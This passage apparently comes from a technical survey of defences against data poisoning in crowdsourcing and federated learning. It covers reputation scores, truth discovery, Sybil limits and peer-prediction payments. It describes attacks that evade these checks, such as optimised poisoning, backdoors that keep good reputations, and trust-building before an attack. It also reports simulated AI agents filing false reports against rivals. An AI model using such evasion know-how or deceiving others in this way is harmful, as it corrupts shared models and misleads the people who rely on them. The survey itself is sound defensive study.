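Suppose the attacker's fifty phones scatter their reports as widely as honest phones do, but around 45 km/h instead of 50. Each report is off by half a standard deviation on average, so it will usually pass any check on single reports. But the average of n reports from one phone has a standard error of 10/√n km/h. Over 36 reports that is 1.67 km/h, and a lasting error of 5 km/h is three times as large. In general, an error of *b* standard deviations reaches three standard errors after

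n = (3/*b*)²

reports. An error of 1 km/h would take 900 reports, or 15 hours at one report a minute.

If the server excludes every phone whose average lies more than three standard errors below the true speed, it catches only about half of the attacker's 50 phones after 36 reports, because their averages scatter around the threshold. It also excludes about one of the 950 honest phones. After 100 reports, it catches about 49 of the attacker's phones.

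Scoring phones by their history works only if each phone keeps the same identity from one report to the next. It also needs a usable consensus, because the server doesn't know the true speed and has to compare each phone with the others. Here the attacker shifts the overall average by just 0.25 km/h, but at three in the morning, when the attacker's phones are in the majority, the honest phones would get the bad record.

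Scoring by history also works only if honest contributors have no lasting bias. Suppose some drivers are habitually cautious and others fast, so that honest drivers' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 3 km/h. About 45 of the 950 honest drivers would then average at least 5 km/h too slow. That is nearly as many as the attacker's phones, and collecting more reports would not separate the two groups.

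### Counting good and bad reports

In *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing*, Wu and Konstantinidis (2025) define reputation as a collective perception of how trustworthy someone is, based on pooled information such as ratings. They find that most existing systems score participants' behavior and neglect the quality of the data they share.

One of the simplest scores is the Beta reputation score, named after the probability distribution behind it. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, use a version that works as follows:

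1. Credit each newcomer with two imaginary good reports and one bad one.
2. Judge each real report good or bad, and count the good ones (*v*) and the bad ones (*f*).
3. Set the score to (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*).

A contributor's score is the fraction of their reports that are good, after adding two imaginary good reports and one imaginary bad one. A newcomer therefore starts at 2/3, and a contributor with eight good reports and two bad ones scores 10/13, or 0.77. The imaginary reports keep a single early mistake from ruining a score, and their effect shrinks as real reports accumulate.

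Scoring contributors by their history requires a way to assess each report. Ye and Steinhardt use a small language model, because their reports are accusations of rule-breaking that a model can check. A server that receives only speeds cannot check them this way and has to rely on contributors' agreement with one another.

### Estimating truth and reliability together

Truth discovery is a family of methods that estimate the true values and the contributors' reliability in turn. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, describe a widely used one called CRH:

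1. Give every contributor the same weight.
2. Estimate each true value as the weighted average of the reports about it.
3. For each contributor, add up the squared distances between their reports and the estimates. Set the contributor's weight to log(total for all contributors / total for this contributor).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

If the fifty phones always report 0, CRH eventually gives each of them a weight of about 4.5, compared with 7.6 for an honest phone. The error in the average speed falls from 2.5 km/h to 1.5 km/h, which is still more than double the median's 0.66 km/h. The logarithm keeps the weights close together when there are many contributors, so even very bad contributors still have some influence.

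CRH does even worse if the fifty phones always report exactly 40. Squared distance combines bias with scatter, and honest reports scatter while these false ones don't. The attacker's phones have a mean squared distance from the estimate of about 90, compared with about 100 for an honest phone, so CRH gives them slightly more weight. Averaging the signed errors, as in the 36-report test, would expose them.

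Fang and colleagues designed an attack that exploits this weakness. The attacker knows the method and the honest reports, and chooses the false values within the honest range that do the most damage after CRH has adjusted the weights. The fake workers agree with the majority on items where a false value would achieve little, and this raises their weight on the other items. When 20% of the workers were fake, the fake workers received higher weights than the honest ones.

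In one test, 38 honest workers and four fake ones rated the emotion in 700 texts on a scale from −100 to 100. The average squared error on the targeted texts rose to 93.69, which corresponds to a typical shift of about 10 points on the 200-point scale.

They also propose two defences. The first sorts the reports on each item by value, divides them into a few groups and takes the median of the groups' weighted averages. The second removes the workers whose absence would change the estimates most. The removal method did better, but it requires the number of fake workers as an input. It might also remove an honest worker who is the only one to report something new.

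Li, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Enhance the Quality of Mobile Crowdsensing Data Without Ground Truth?*, adapt truth discovery to phone sensing, where often only one or two people report on a place at a given time. Their method, PRBTD, looks for support in reports from other places and times:

1. Predict the current value in each area with a neural network trained on past reports.
2. Measure how far each new report departs from the prediction, and split that error into a part typical of the area and a part specific to the user.
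3. Compare these two-part errors between reports. Reports with similar errors support each other, and reports with opposite errors count against each other.
4. Score each report from its sender's reputation and from the support of other reports, weighted by their senders' reputations.
5. Raise the sender's reputation if the report scores above a threshold, and lower it, at a faster rate, if it doesn't.
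6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the scores settle.

The predictions can be wrong, but the pattern of errors may still help identify honest reports. For example, if a sudden jam makes every prediction on neighbouring roads too high, honest reports from those roads will all fall below the predictions and so support each other. In simulations with real-world data, PRBTD identified malicious users more accurately than existing methods.

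PRBTD needs no clean reference set, but it assumes that fewer than half of the users are malicious and that an honest user's errors average zero over time. It also learns to predict from averages of past reports, so an attacker who has shifted those averages for months has already influenced its predictions.

The method's basic formula for agreement also assumes that users act independently. If two users with reputations of 0.8 and 0.7 report the same value, the formula gives it a probability of 1 − 0.2 × 0.3, or 94%, of being correct. If ten fake accounts with reputations of 0.5 agreed on a false value, it would get a probability of 99.9%. Contradictory reports can lower the final score, but only if enough honest users are nearby to send them.

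### Comparing an update with its sender's past

In federated learning, the participating devices or institutions, known as clients, send the server only updates to a shared model, so the server can't inspect their data. One defence, FLTrust, gives the server a small clean dataset. In each round, the server trains on this dataset and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction to its own update. But Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026) point out in *PoCQ* that hospitals training a model together would struggle to assemble such a dataset, because patient records can't leave the hospitals.

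FLDetector, which Zaixi Zhang, Xiaoyu Cao and colleagues published in 2022, replaces the clean dataset with each client's own past. It relies on the fact that an honest client's update changes in a predictable way when the shared model changes:

1. Predict each client's next update as its last update + H × (latest change in the shared model), where H estimates how quickly updates change as the model does. The server computes H from recent rounds.
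2. Measure the distance between the predicted update and the one that arrives, relative to the other clients' distances.
3. Average these distances over the last several rounds to get a suspicion score.
4. Test whether the scores form more than one group. If they do, split the clients into two groups and remove the one with the higher average score.

Judging clients by their own history makes FLDetector much fairer to unusual ones. A hospital that treats mostly rare diseases sends unusual updates, but they are consistent with its earlier ones. A client that trains faithfully on the same false labels every round would probably be consistent too, so the method is better at detecting attackers who fabricate updates than attackers who poison their data. Concept drift can cause false alarms, because an honest client's updates stop matching its earlier ones when its patients suddenly change.

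### Why rules without memory fail

Many defences for federated learning replace the average of the updates with something harder to shift, such as the median, and keep no record from one round to the next. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) prove in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that no such defence can fully succeed.

In the road example, fifty reports of 0 in every round could come from the same fifty false phones, or from a different fifty honest drivers each time who are queuing to turn off. The true mean differs between the two cases, but a rule that ignores who sent the reports gives the same answer in both, so it must be wrong in at least one. Recording the senders would soon distinguish the cases, because over 36 rounds an honest phone would report 0 about twice and a false phone 36 times.

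The proof constructs the same ambiguity for a model with one parameter, *x*. Let δ be the largest share of workers (the devices that compute updates) the attacker controls, σ² the variance of honest workers' gradients, and μ the curvature of the error being minimised.

1. In the first problem, all workers are honest. Their gradient is usually μ*x*, but with a small probability *p* = δ/6 it is μ*x* − σ/√*p*. The rare values pull the best *x* to σ√*p*/μ.
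2. In the second problem, every honest gradient is μ*x*, so the best *x* is 0. The corrupt workers imitate the rare values, in the same numbers as before.
3. If there are enough workers, then with probability at least one half, the corrupt ones can keep this up in every round. A rule that ignores who sent what can't tell the problems apart.
4. The two best values of *x* differ, so in at least one problem the model is left with an error of the order of δσ²/μ.

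The theorem establishes a minimum error that further training can't remove, not the eventual divergence that Karimireddy and colleagues describe. This error is small if the attacker controls few workers and the gradients vary little. It grows without limit only as μ approaches zero.

Their remedy is momentum, a running average that each worker keeps of its own gradients. In round *t*, an honest worker with gradient *g*ₜ sends

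*m*ₜ = (1 − β)*g*ₜ + β*m*ₜ₋₁

instead of *g*ₜ. With β at 0.9, this averages roughly the last ten gradients. Random noise largely cancels out, so honest messages move closer together, while a steady push in one direction doesn't cancel and becomes easier to detect. The server doesn't need to store reputations, because the honest workers' messages already contain the history.

The server combines the messages by "centred clipping". It measures each message's deviation from the previous round's result, shortens any deviation that exceeds a limit, and adds the average to that result. This resembles the filter centred on its own last mean, which fifty phones could drag to zero when its cut-off was 5 km/h. But clipping shortens distant reports instead of discarding them, so honest phones keep pulling the estimate back even when it is far from their reports. With the same 5 km/h limit, the error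 on the road would settle at about 0.7 km/h.

In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, usually with five of them corrupt, momentum generally improved every rule tried. With clipping, accuracy under the stealthiest attacks came close to accuracy without an attacker. The formal guarantee for clipping is much weaker, since it covers at most 10% corrupt workers and includes a constant of 4,000.

Scoring workers by their history depends on the same workers staying corrupt. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if the attacker can corrupt a different group in each round, the minimum error applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) tests less extreme changes in a simulation with three workers and 3,000 rounds. When the attack moved from one worker to another, the error stopped falling at a suboptimal level for every momentum setting tried.

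### Honest contributors who look suspicious

Scoring contributors by agreement penalizes honest ones who differ from the majority. Karimireddy and colleagues showed this with no attacker present, using handwritten digits in which each class was half as common as the one before. Models trained with median-based rules learned only the two most common of the ten classes, because updates from the rare classes looked like outliers.

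Abed and colleagues measured how often reputation systems exclude such contributors. They simulated 20 institutions that train a shared model on images of colon tissue, each with a different mix of tissue types. Four were malicious. They ran the simulation for five kinds of attack, for a total of 20 malicious participants and 80 honest ones. Two existing systems, VBFL and LBFL, have participants retrain one another's updates and test them on their own data. PoCQ, the new system, instead compares the size and direction of each update with the median of a few others.

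| System | Malicious participants excluded (of 20) | Honest participants excluded (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| PoCQ | 8 | 4 |
| VBFL | 12 | 25 |
| LBFL | 12 | 42 |

LBFL rejected 81% of honest updates even when nobody was attacking, presumably because a model trained on one institution's tissue types does badly on another's. Abed and colleagues had already given both older systems the most lenient settings at which they still worked, so overly strict thresholds do not explain these figures. However, all the tests used one dataset, and PoCQ excluded fewer attackers than the older systems.

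PoCQ also matches the penalty to the strength of the evidence. It permanently removes participants only for violations that the public record proves, such as copying another participant's update. A participant whose updates merely look unusual loses reputation and may be suspended for five rounds, then ten, twenty and forty if the problem recurs. This lets an honest hospital flagged by chance soon return and contribute its data again.

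Attackers can also look more typical than honest participants. In an attack called LIE ("a little is enough"), malicious participants see all the honest updates and submit the average of these plus a small shift. Their updates had an average similarity of 0.692 to the median direction, where 1 is identical, compared with 0.226 for honest updates. Scoring participants by closeness to the consensus would therefore rank these attackers above the honest hospitals. PoCQ rejected none of the LIE updates when the hospitals' data differed. The attack did little harm with four attackers among twenty participants, since even an undefended model lost only about half a percentage point of accuracy.

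*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (Bouchiha and Blanc, 2026) studies attackers who earn trust while submitting malicious updates. One system, AutoDFL, scores participants by how much their updates improve the model's accuracy. A backdoor doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, so attackers who plant one can still earn good scores. In one test on traffic signs, AutoDFL caught only 18% of malicious updates. Bouchiha and Blanc calculate that attackers facing AutoDFL could keep a reputation of about 0.4 when participants' data differed, compared with about 0.77 for honest participants.

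They respond by basing reputation on a robust filter instead of accuracy. The filter blends each update with its nearest neighbours, giving more weight to updates from participants with good reputations, and then accepts the updates that lie closest together. A participant's reputation rises when its update is accepted and falls when it is rejected. Attackers' reputations fell to about 0.1, though the researchers calculated these scores from the filters' detection rates and didn't record them during training.

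The filter accounts for most of the method's performance. On traffic signs, the version with reputation caught 96% of malicious updates and rejected 22.9% of honest ones. In most tests, the same filter without reputation also caught 96% of malicious updates and rejected 23.5% of honest ones. Under the backdoor attacks, the new method rejected 22% to 26% of honest updates.

Bouchiha and Blanc also found that a larger share of honest updates was rejected when the attack started later. For Multi-Krum, an older filter that accepts the updates closest to their neighbours, this share rose from 7% to 26% when the attack began in round 60 instead of at the start. They suggest that attackers use the extra time to blend in. A simpler explanation is that Multi-Krum accepted 13 of 20 updates in every round, so it rejected seven honest updates in each round before the attack began.

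### Earning trust and spending it

An attacker can behave well until its score is high and then attack. After 100 good reports, a Beta score is 0.99. It then takes 50 consecutive false reports to bring the score down to 0.67, which is what a newcomer gets. A long record protects honest contributors from occasional mistakes, but it also lets a patient attacker do more harm before its score falls.

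Scores can instead give old reports less weight. If each new report counts for 5% of the score and the old score for 95%, fourteen false reports in a row halve a perfect score. But fourteen good reports then restore much of the loss, so an attacker can alternate between false and good reports. To counter this, PRBTD and the system by Bouchiha and Blanc both make reputation fall faster than it rises.

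Ye and Steinhardt studied contributors who mix good and bad reports by simulating AI agents that compete as social media marketers, chatbot services or fishing companies and can report one another for breaking rules. Half of the agents behaved badly. Some of these were models trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations, but they still filed many false reports against rivals when they competed as marketers or chatbots. When any report led to immediate removal, good agents in these two settings were removed almost as fast as bad ones.

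The plain Beta score was a partial remedy, but an agent could retain influence by filing one true report for every two false ones. If each false report instead counts *k* times as much as a true one, an agent that lies with probability *q* eventually settles at a score of

(1 − *q*) / (1 − *q* + *kq*).

If each false report counts three times as much as a true one (*k* = 3), an agent whose reports are true half the time settles at a score of 0.5/(0.5 + 1.5), or 0.25, however many false reports it files. Ye and Steinhardt therefore increase the penalty with each false report, counting the first three times, the second six times, the third nine times and so on, so that the agent's score keeps falling.

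But so does the score of any other contributor who makes mistakes at a steady rate. The table shows both rules applied to a half-honest contributor and to an honest one who is wrong 5% of the time.

| Contributor and rule | After 20 reports | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-honest, fixed threefold penalty | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Half-honest, escalating penalty | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
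| Honest but 5% wrong, fixed threefold penalty | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Honest but 5% wrong, escalating penalty | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, too few for this problem to appear. Over those rounds, the escalating rule was the most reliable of the five tested, ranking first or second in 11 of 12 settings. For a stream that runs for years, the rule would need to discount old mistakes or tolerate a normal error rate, and either change would again let attackers submit some poisoned data without a lasting penalty.

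Colluding contributors can also attack other people's scores. In systems where participants vote on one another's updates, corrupt voters can reject honest updates to ruin the contributors' reputations, an attack called bad-mouthing. PoCQ requires each voter to publish the measurements behind its vote, so others can recompute them and expose a false rejection. This works only while honest updates determine the median. When corrupt participants reversed the direction of their updates, PoCQ withstood eight attackers among twenty participants. With ten, it rejected 96% of honest updates and the model's accuracy fell to 13%.

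### The price of a new identity

All these scores are much less useful if a contributor with a bad record can open another account. In Ye and Steinhardt's system, a half-honest agent with a score of 0.25 would raise its score to 0.67 by returning as a newcomer. An attacker can also open many accounts at once, which is known as a Sybil attack.

In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart containing 99 phones through Berlin and made Google Maps show a traffic jam. Scoring each phone on the accuracy of its past speed reports would not have stopped this, because the phones were moving slowly, as they reported, and the false signal came from one handcart looking like many vehicles.

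Maffiola, Longari and colleagues (2025) cite this attack in *GOLIATH* as a reason to build a different kind of traffic map. Their software runs on a car's built-in entertainment system. Cars detect one another by short-range radio and report their own positions and those of their neighbours. A car's reputation depends on whether its past records were correct. An attacker would presumably need a car, or a convincing imitation of one, for each false identity. For federated learning, Karimireddy and colleagues suggest a simpler approach of registering participants in advance and perhaps checking their identification. Hospitals can do this easily, but a public map or chatbot that did so might lose many honest users.

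The influence limiter, which Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami published in 2007, accepts that some accounts will be fake and limits what they can do together. They designed it for recommender systems, but it could also apply to a map that forecasts whether a road will be jammed:

1. Give each new account a tiny reputation, such as R = 0.001.
2. When an account sends a report, calculate the forecast without it, *p*, and the forecast the system would make if it fully believed the report, *q*.
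3. Move the forecast only a fraction of the way from *p* to *q*. The fraction, β, is R or 1, whichever is smaller.
4. Once the outcome is known, add β × (squared error of *p* − squared error of *q*) to the account's reputation.

Helpful reports raise an account's reputation R, and harmful ones lower it. Because squared error is convex, the harm from moving part of the way towards a bad forecast is never more than the reputation the account loses in step 4. Reputation can't fall below zero, since the largest possible loss is β. An account's net harm, meaning its total harm minus any good it has done, therefore never exceeds its starting reputation. Fifty fake accounts that each start at 0.001 can together do at most 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 units of net harm, where one unit is the harm from a single forecast that is certain and wrong.

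This holds however long the attack lasts and however the accounts coordinate. It also holds for attackers who build trust first, because the harm they do can exceed the good they have done by at most 0.05. But the limiter treats all forecasts as equally important. An attacker could build reputation on quiet roads at night and use it on a motorway at rush hour, where the same numerical error affects far more people.

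The drawback is that the system ignores most of what honest newcomers know. Suppose each report from an honest account would reduce the squared error by 0.1 if the system fully believed it. The account's reputation then grows by 10% per report, and it takes 73 reports to rise from 0.001 to full influence. Over that period, the reports could have prevented 7.3 units of error, but the method guarantees a reduction of only about one unit. A starting reputation ten times smaller would limit fake accounts ten times as tightly, but each honest newcomer would need about 24 more reports to reach full influence.

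In 2008 Resnick and Sami proved that any recommender system that limits the damage from *n* false identities to *c* must discard some useful information from each honest rater, in an amount that grows with log(*n*/*c*). Preparing for a thousand times as many fake accounts therefore adds only a fixed amount to the loss per rater, which makes scoring by history practical for contributors who stay a long time. It works less well for data from drivers on a road, because many of them pass only once.

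The limiter also requires that each outcome eventually be known. A recommender system can record the outcome when the user watches the film and rates it. A traffic map would need a speed sensor by the road, and for many chatbot ratings no later event reveals whether the rater was honest.

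## Paying for honest data when answers cannot be checked

Operators can try to make poisoning unprofitable instead of identifying it. If contributors earn more for honest data than for false data, they have a reason to be honest even when nobody can check their answers. How well this works depends on why someone sends bad data. Careless contributors put in too little effort. Selfish ones want the most pay for the least work and will lie if lying pays better. Hostile ones want the system to go wrong or stand to profit when it does.

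### Deposits and gains from outside

Suppose a contributor leaves a deposit D with each item and loses it with probability q if the item is poisoned. If the poisoned item is worth G to an attacker, sending it brings an expected profit of G − qD. The deposit therefore deters the attacker only if

qD > G.

If G is $2 and the operator catches 20% of poisoned items, D must exceed $10. With a false positive rate of 1%, an honest contributor loses about 10 cents per item on average, which the operator can easily make up for with higher pay.

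This is manageable when the $2 is a fee that the system itself pays, because the operator knows the fee and can change it. An attacker may gain much more from outside the system. Suppose someone can make $50,000 from an hour-long false traffic jam. Fifty phones that report once a minute send 3,000 reports in that hour, each worth about $17 to the attacker, so the deposit must exceed $83 per report. The 950 honest phones send 57,000 reports in the same hour, and the system wrongly keeps 570 of their deposits, or about $47,500. They would lose this much every hour, even without an attack.

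In general, if f is the false positive rate and ε the attacker's share of the items, honest contributors together lose at least

G × (f/q) × (1 − ε)/ε,

where G is now the attacker's total gain. Deterrence therefore costs the most when an attacker needs very little poison. If 250 documents are enough for a backdoor worth $1 million, the deposit at q = 20% must exceed $20,000 per document.

Outside gains cause trouble even when the truth eventually comes out. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, study a city that asks experts how likely a flood is, spends money on barriers accordingly, and later pays the experts for accuracy. Some experts profit from the barriers. Under a standard payment rule, exaggerating a probability by δ costs an expert Bδ² on average, where B is the size of the payments. If the exaggeration also brings an outside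 gain of *c*δ, the most profitable one is

δ = *c*/(2B).

With B at $1,000 and *c* at $200, an expert who believes the risk is 30% reports 40%. Doubling the payments halves the lie but doesn't remove it, because a very small lie costs the expert almost nothing. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no payment rule with a finite budget can guarantee an undistorted decision, unless the decision ignores the experts. Consulting more experts on the same budget reduces the distortion, but gives each expert less reason to put in effort.

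The result is better if the outside gain is a bribe proportional to the city's spending. The briber must then pay the expert even for spending that would have happened anyway, so a large enough budget can make bribery unprofitable. If the briber could see the reports and pay for one particular lie, the bribe would have to cover only the expert's small loss, and the protection would presumably disappear.

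### Paying people to predict one another

For many streams, the operator never learns the truth and can only compare people's reports with each other. Paying two people when their answers match, the obvious rule, can discourage honesty. Someone who had a bad meal at a popular restaurant still expects most other diners to say it was good, so they are more likely to be paid if they say so too.

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) solved this problem with a method called peer prediction. In its example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. A user has an 85% chance of a good experience if the quality is high and a 45% chance if it is low. Anna and Ben try the product separately. If Anna's experience is good, the chance that Ben's is also good is 71%. If hers is bad, the chance that his is good is still 54%.

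The operator uses Anna's report to predict Ben's, then pays her based on the probability that the prediction gave to Ben's actual report. One suitable payment is the logarithm of that probability plus a constant, which is 2 here to keep the payments positive.

| Anna's report | Payment if Ben reports "good" | Payment if Ben reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.66 | 0.76 |
| Bad | 1.38 | 1.23 |

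Suppose Ben is honest and Anna's experience was bad. Reporting "bad" earns her 0.54 × 1.38 + 0.46 × 1.23 = 1.31 on average, while reporting "good" earns her 1.25. If her experience was good, she earns 1.40 on average by being honest and 1.34 by lying. The same holds for Ben, so honesty is an equilibrium, in which neither gains by changing strategy alone.

But if Ben always says "good", Anna earns 1.66 by doing the same and only 1.38 by saying "bad". Always saying "good" is therefore also an equilibrium. It pays more than honesty, which averages 1.37, and neither of them has to try the product. Always saying "bad" is a third equilibrium, but it pays only 1.23.

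The operator must also know all the probabilities in the example. Without clean data, the operator would probably estimate them from past reports, which an attacker may have poisoned.

### Making a fixed answer less profitable

The peer truth serum needs less prior knowledge. *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) proposes paying people for matching a peer's answer, and paying more when that answer is rare in the public record of past reports. If R(*r*) is the share of past reports that gave answer *r*, a match on *r* pays 1/R(*r*). With 65% of past reports good and 35% bad, a match on "good" pays 1.54 and one on "bad" pays 2.86. After a bad experience, Anna earns about 1.3 on average by being honest and 0.8 by lying. Someone who knows only the public record expects exactly 1 from either answer, so guessing the popular answer has no advantage.

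The method requires contributors to start with similar beliefs, close to the public record. Each observation must also raise the probability of the observed answer by a larger factor than it raises the probability of any other answer. When conditions change and the record becomes outdated, contributors may misreport, but only by choosing answers that the record under-represents. Faltings and colleagues prove that the record still approaches the truth if contributors' beliefs are more accurate than the record.

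They assume that contributors don't collude. If everyone agrees to say "bad", each match at first pays 2.86. As these reports enter the record, the payment falls towards 1, which is less than honest reports earn, but by then the record consists mostly of false reports. Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, examine cases where some or all contributors collude, and use an algorithm to search for suitable payments for each.

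A better remedy for fixed answers is to compare reports on several tasks. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, build on a rule by Dasgupta and Ghosh. Suppose Anna and Ben both rate product 1, Anna also rates product 2, and Ben also rates product 3. The operator pays each of them as follows:

1. Add 1 if their ratings of product 1 match.
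2. Subtract 1 if Anna's rating of product 2 matches Ben's rating of product 3.

Two raters each gain 1 if their ratings of the same product match and lose 1 if their ratings of different products match. They don't know which products will be used for which comparison. If both always say "good", the gain and loss cancel, so they earn nothing. If both are honest, their ratings match 62.5% of the time on the same product and 54.5% of the time on different products, so each earns 0.08 on average.

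With more than two possible answers, this rule can reward vagueness. Graders who mark essays from one to five often differ by one mark, so they would match more often if they agreed to report every two as a one. Correlated agreement, the version that Shnayder and colleagues propose, also pays for two different answers if they tend to occur together. For answers *i* and *j*, the operator needs to know the sign of

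P(*i* and *j*) − P(*i*)P(*j*),

but not the probabilities themselves. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) adds that honesty is strictly best if no two answers have the same pattern of signs. Shnayder and colleagues also show how to learn the signs from reports on many tasks, which would let an attacker's reports influence the payment rule.

People can still earn as much by coordinating some lies as by being honest. If everyone reports good products as bad and bad ones as good, their reports match as often as honest ones would. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) shows that such relabelling is an equilibrium in every non-trivial mechanism and that in some settings it pays at least as much as telling the truth. Shnayder and colleagues consider such relabelling unlikely because people would have to coordinate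 for no extra pay, but an attacker who controls most of the accounts can coordinate them easily.

A hostile minority is less of a problem for honest participants. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) uses correlated agreement to pay participants who train a shared model. In the product example, if a share ε of raters always reports the opposite of their experience, an honest rater earns 0.08(1 − 2ε) on average, which is positive as long as fewer than half the raters are hostile. At ε = 5%, an honest rater earns 0.072 per shared product and a hostile one loses the same amount. If one unit is worth a dollar, lying costs a rater about 14 cents per product, so anyone who gains more than that from a false rating will still submit it.

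Peer prediction generally doesn't account for outside incentives to misreport. Shnayder and colleagues explicitly exclude people who misreport a restaurant's quality to bring it more business, and Wüthrich and colleagues know of no peer prediction model that handles such incentives.

### Buying whole datasets

*Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction* (Chen, Shen and Zheng, 2020) extends the idea to a buyer who has no test data and wants datasets from several sellers. It follows *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016), which proposes paying people according to how much information their reports share with other people's reports. Altering honest data can only reduce that shared information on average.

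Let θ be the unknown quantity that the buyer wants to learn. The buyer calculates what each dataset implies about θ and measures the agreement between two datasets as

Σ p(θ | D₁) p(θ | D₂) / p(θ), summed over the possible values of θ.

The score is the logarithm of this sum, rescaled so that no payment is negative and the total stays within budget.

Suppose θ has two equally likely values, an honest dataset points to the right one 90% of the time, and the buyer has $1,000 for two sellers. The sum is 1.64 if the datasets agree and 0.36 if they don't. After rescaling, each seller gets $500 if the datasets agree and nothing otherwise. Two honest sellers agree 82% of the time, so each expects $410. A seller who reverses the data while the other stays honest expects $90.

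But a seller with no data who invents a dataset can expect to earn $250. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary with fake data still gets paid, and that fake accounts make this worse. This happens because the scheme promises never to charge sellers, in order to attract honest ones. Requiring a deposit would remove this free income but might discourage honest sellers.

The buyer needs an accepted prior for θ and a model for calculating what each dataset implies. The datasets must be independent once θ is known, so sellers who copied the same source would break the method. The buyer must also verify sellers' identities so that each seller submits only one dataset.

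When data are collected repeatedly, Chen and colleagues delay payment by a day. A seller's score rises when their data agree with the other sellers' data from the same day, and falls when they agree equally well with the others' data from the next day. This keeps payments bounded for any data distribution, but it assumes that each day is an independent draw from the same overall distribution, which is false under concept drift.

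### Refunds decided by the model

Harris and Waggoner (2019), in *Decentralized & Collaborative AI on Blockchain*, apply deposits to a model that strangers train continuously. A program on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain, holds the model and the money. The version that needs no test data works like this:

1. The operator publishes a model that already classifies most examples correctly.
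2. A contributor submits a labelled example with a deposit, which is larger if someone has updated the model recently. The model learns from the example immediately.
3. After a waiting period, perhaps a week, the contributor can reclaim the deposit if the model now gives the example the same label.
4. If it gives a different label, contributors who have already earned refunds can claim parts of the deposit, in proportion to their number of refunds.

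Later contributors therefore decide who gets a refund, because their data determine whether the model's prediction matches the example's label. In a simulation with film reviews, Harris and Waggoner trained the initial model on 8% of the data and let one honest and one malicious contributor submit the rest. The malicious contributor was willing to pay about twice as much in deposits but submitted about a sixth as often. The model stayed accurate, and the honest contributor made a profit.

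Harris (2020), in *Analysis of Models for Decentralized and Collaborative AI on Blockchain*, repeated the test with three kinds of model on three tasks. The malicious contributor always submitted the wrong label, once an hour on average, while the honest one updated the model about every ten minutes. The honest contributor profited and the malicious one lost money in all nine combinations. The models generally stayed accurate, but one that distinguished cycling from running became much less accurate several times before recovering.

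These results depend partly on clean data. Harris's honest contributor checks the model's accuracy on a test set and submits less often when accuracy falls. Without the test set, honest contributors could keep leaving deposits with a corrupted model.

In this scheme, the q in the deterrence condition is the probability that the model rejects a poisoned label when the refund is due. A successful attack lowers q. Suppose the attacker corrupts the model until its predictions match 90% of the poisoned labels and only 60% of the honest ones. With deposits of $50, a poisoned item costs the attacker $5 on average, while an honest item costs its contributor $20. The attacker can also claim part of the honest deposits. Harris notes that an attacker with fewer refunds can claim only a limited share at first, but in the simulations, after nine days either contributor could take whatever remained.

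An attacker with a narrow target might never lose a deposit. Nobody else submits examples about an invented animal or a secret trigger, so no later data correct the model, and the attacker gets a full refund. But the first honest person to report a new kind of spam may lose a deposit because the old model does not classify it as spam. Harris and Waggoner also warn that contributors may submit only examples whose labels the model already predicts, which earns refunds but does little to improve the model.

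They acknowledge that a wealthy and determined attacker can corrupt the model, and suggest that users return to an earlier version from the public ledger. In their other payment scheme, a sponsor supplies a test set and pays each contributor according to how much their data reduces the model's error on it. This avoids using the model to judge its own training data, but works only if the test set is clean.

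### Two hundred clean images

Commey, Sarpong and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning*, also rely on a test set. In each round, participants send the server updated copies of a shared model. The server measures each copy's error on a private validation set, pays 10 units if the error is below 2.5, and averages only the copies that pass. Training costs a participant 2 units. If honest copies pass with probability *p* and poisoned ones with probability *p*′, the expected profits are

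10*p* − 2 for honesty and 10*p*′ − 2 for poisoning.

The first is close to 8 and the second close to −2 if the validation set separates them well. The mechanism is "Bayesian" because the server knows what share of participants is malicious but not which ones.

They tested it with 100 participants on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Malicious participants shifted every label to the next class. The table gives the final accuracy when half the participants were malicious.

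| Method | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 43.5% | 35.4% |
| Krum, which picks the copy closest to its neighbours | 81.6% | 0.3% |
| Payment mechanism | 96.7% | 80.7% |

Krum's 0.3% is far worse than the 10% expected from guessing, so it had presumably chosen a copy that had learned the shifted labels.

Commey and colleagues' method relies on a trusted validation set of 200 examples, which their definition requires to be clean, even though they contrast the method with defences that rely on a trusted data source. In the experiment, all the protection came from this set. The simulated attackers didn't respond to payments and kept sending poisoned copies, which the server kept rejecting.

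Once the server's model was good enough to pass, a selfish participant could return it unchanged and earn 10 without doing any training. The threshold is also loose. If the error is the usual cross-entropy, a model that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10% scores 2.3 and passes. A backdoored copy that works well on ordinary images would pass too, so its sender would collect the payment as well as the outside gain, which the formula for the attacker's profit omits. Commey and colleagues leave backdoors to future work.

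### Evaluators who may lie

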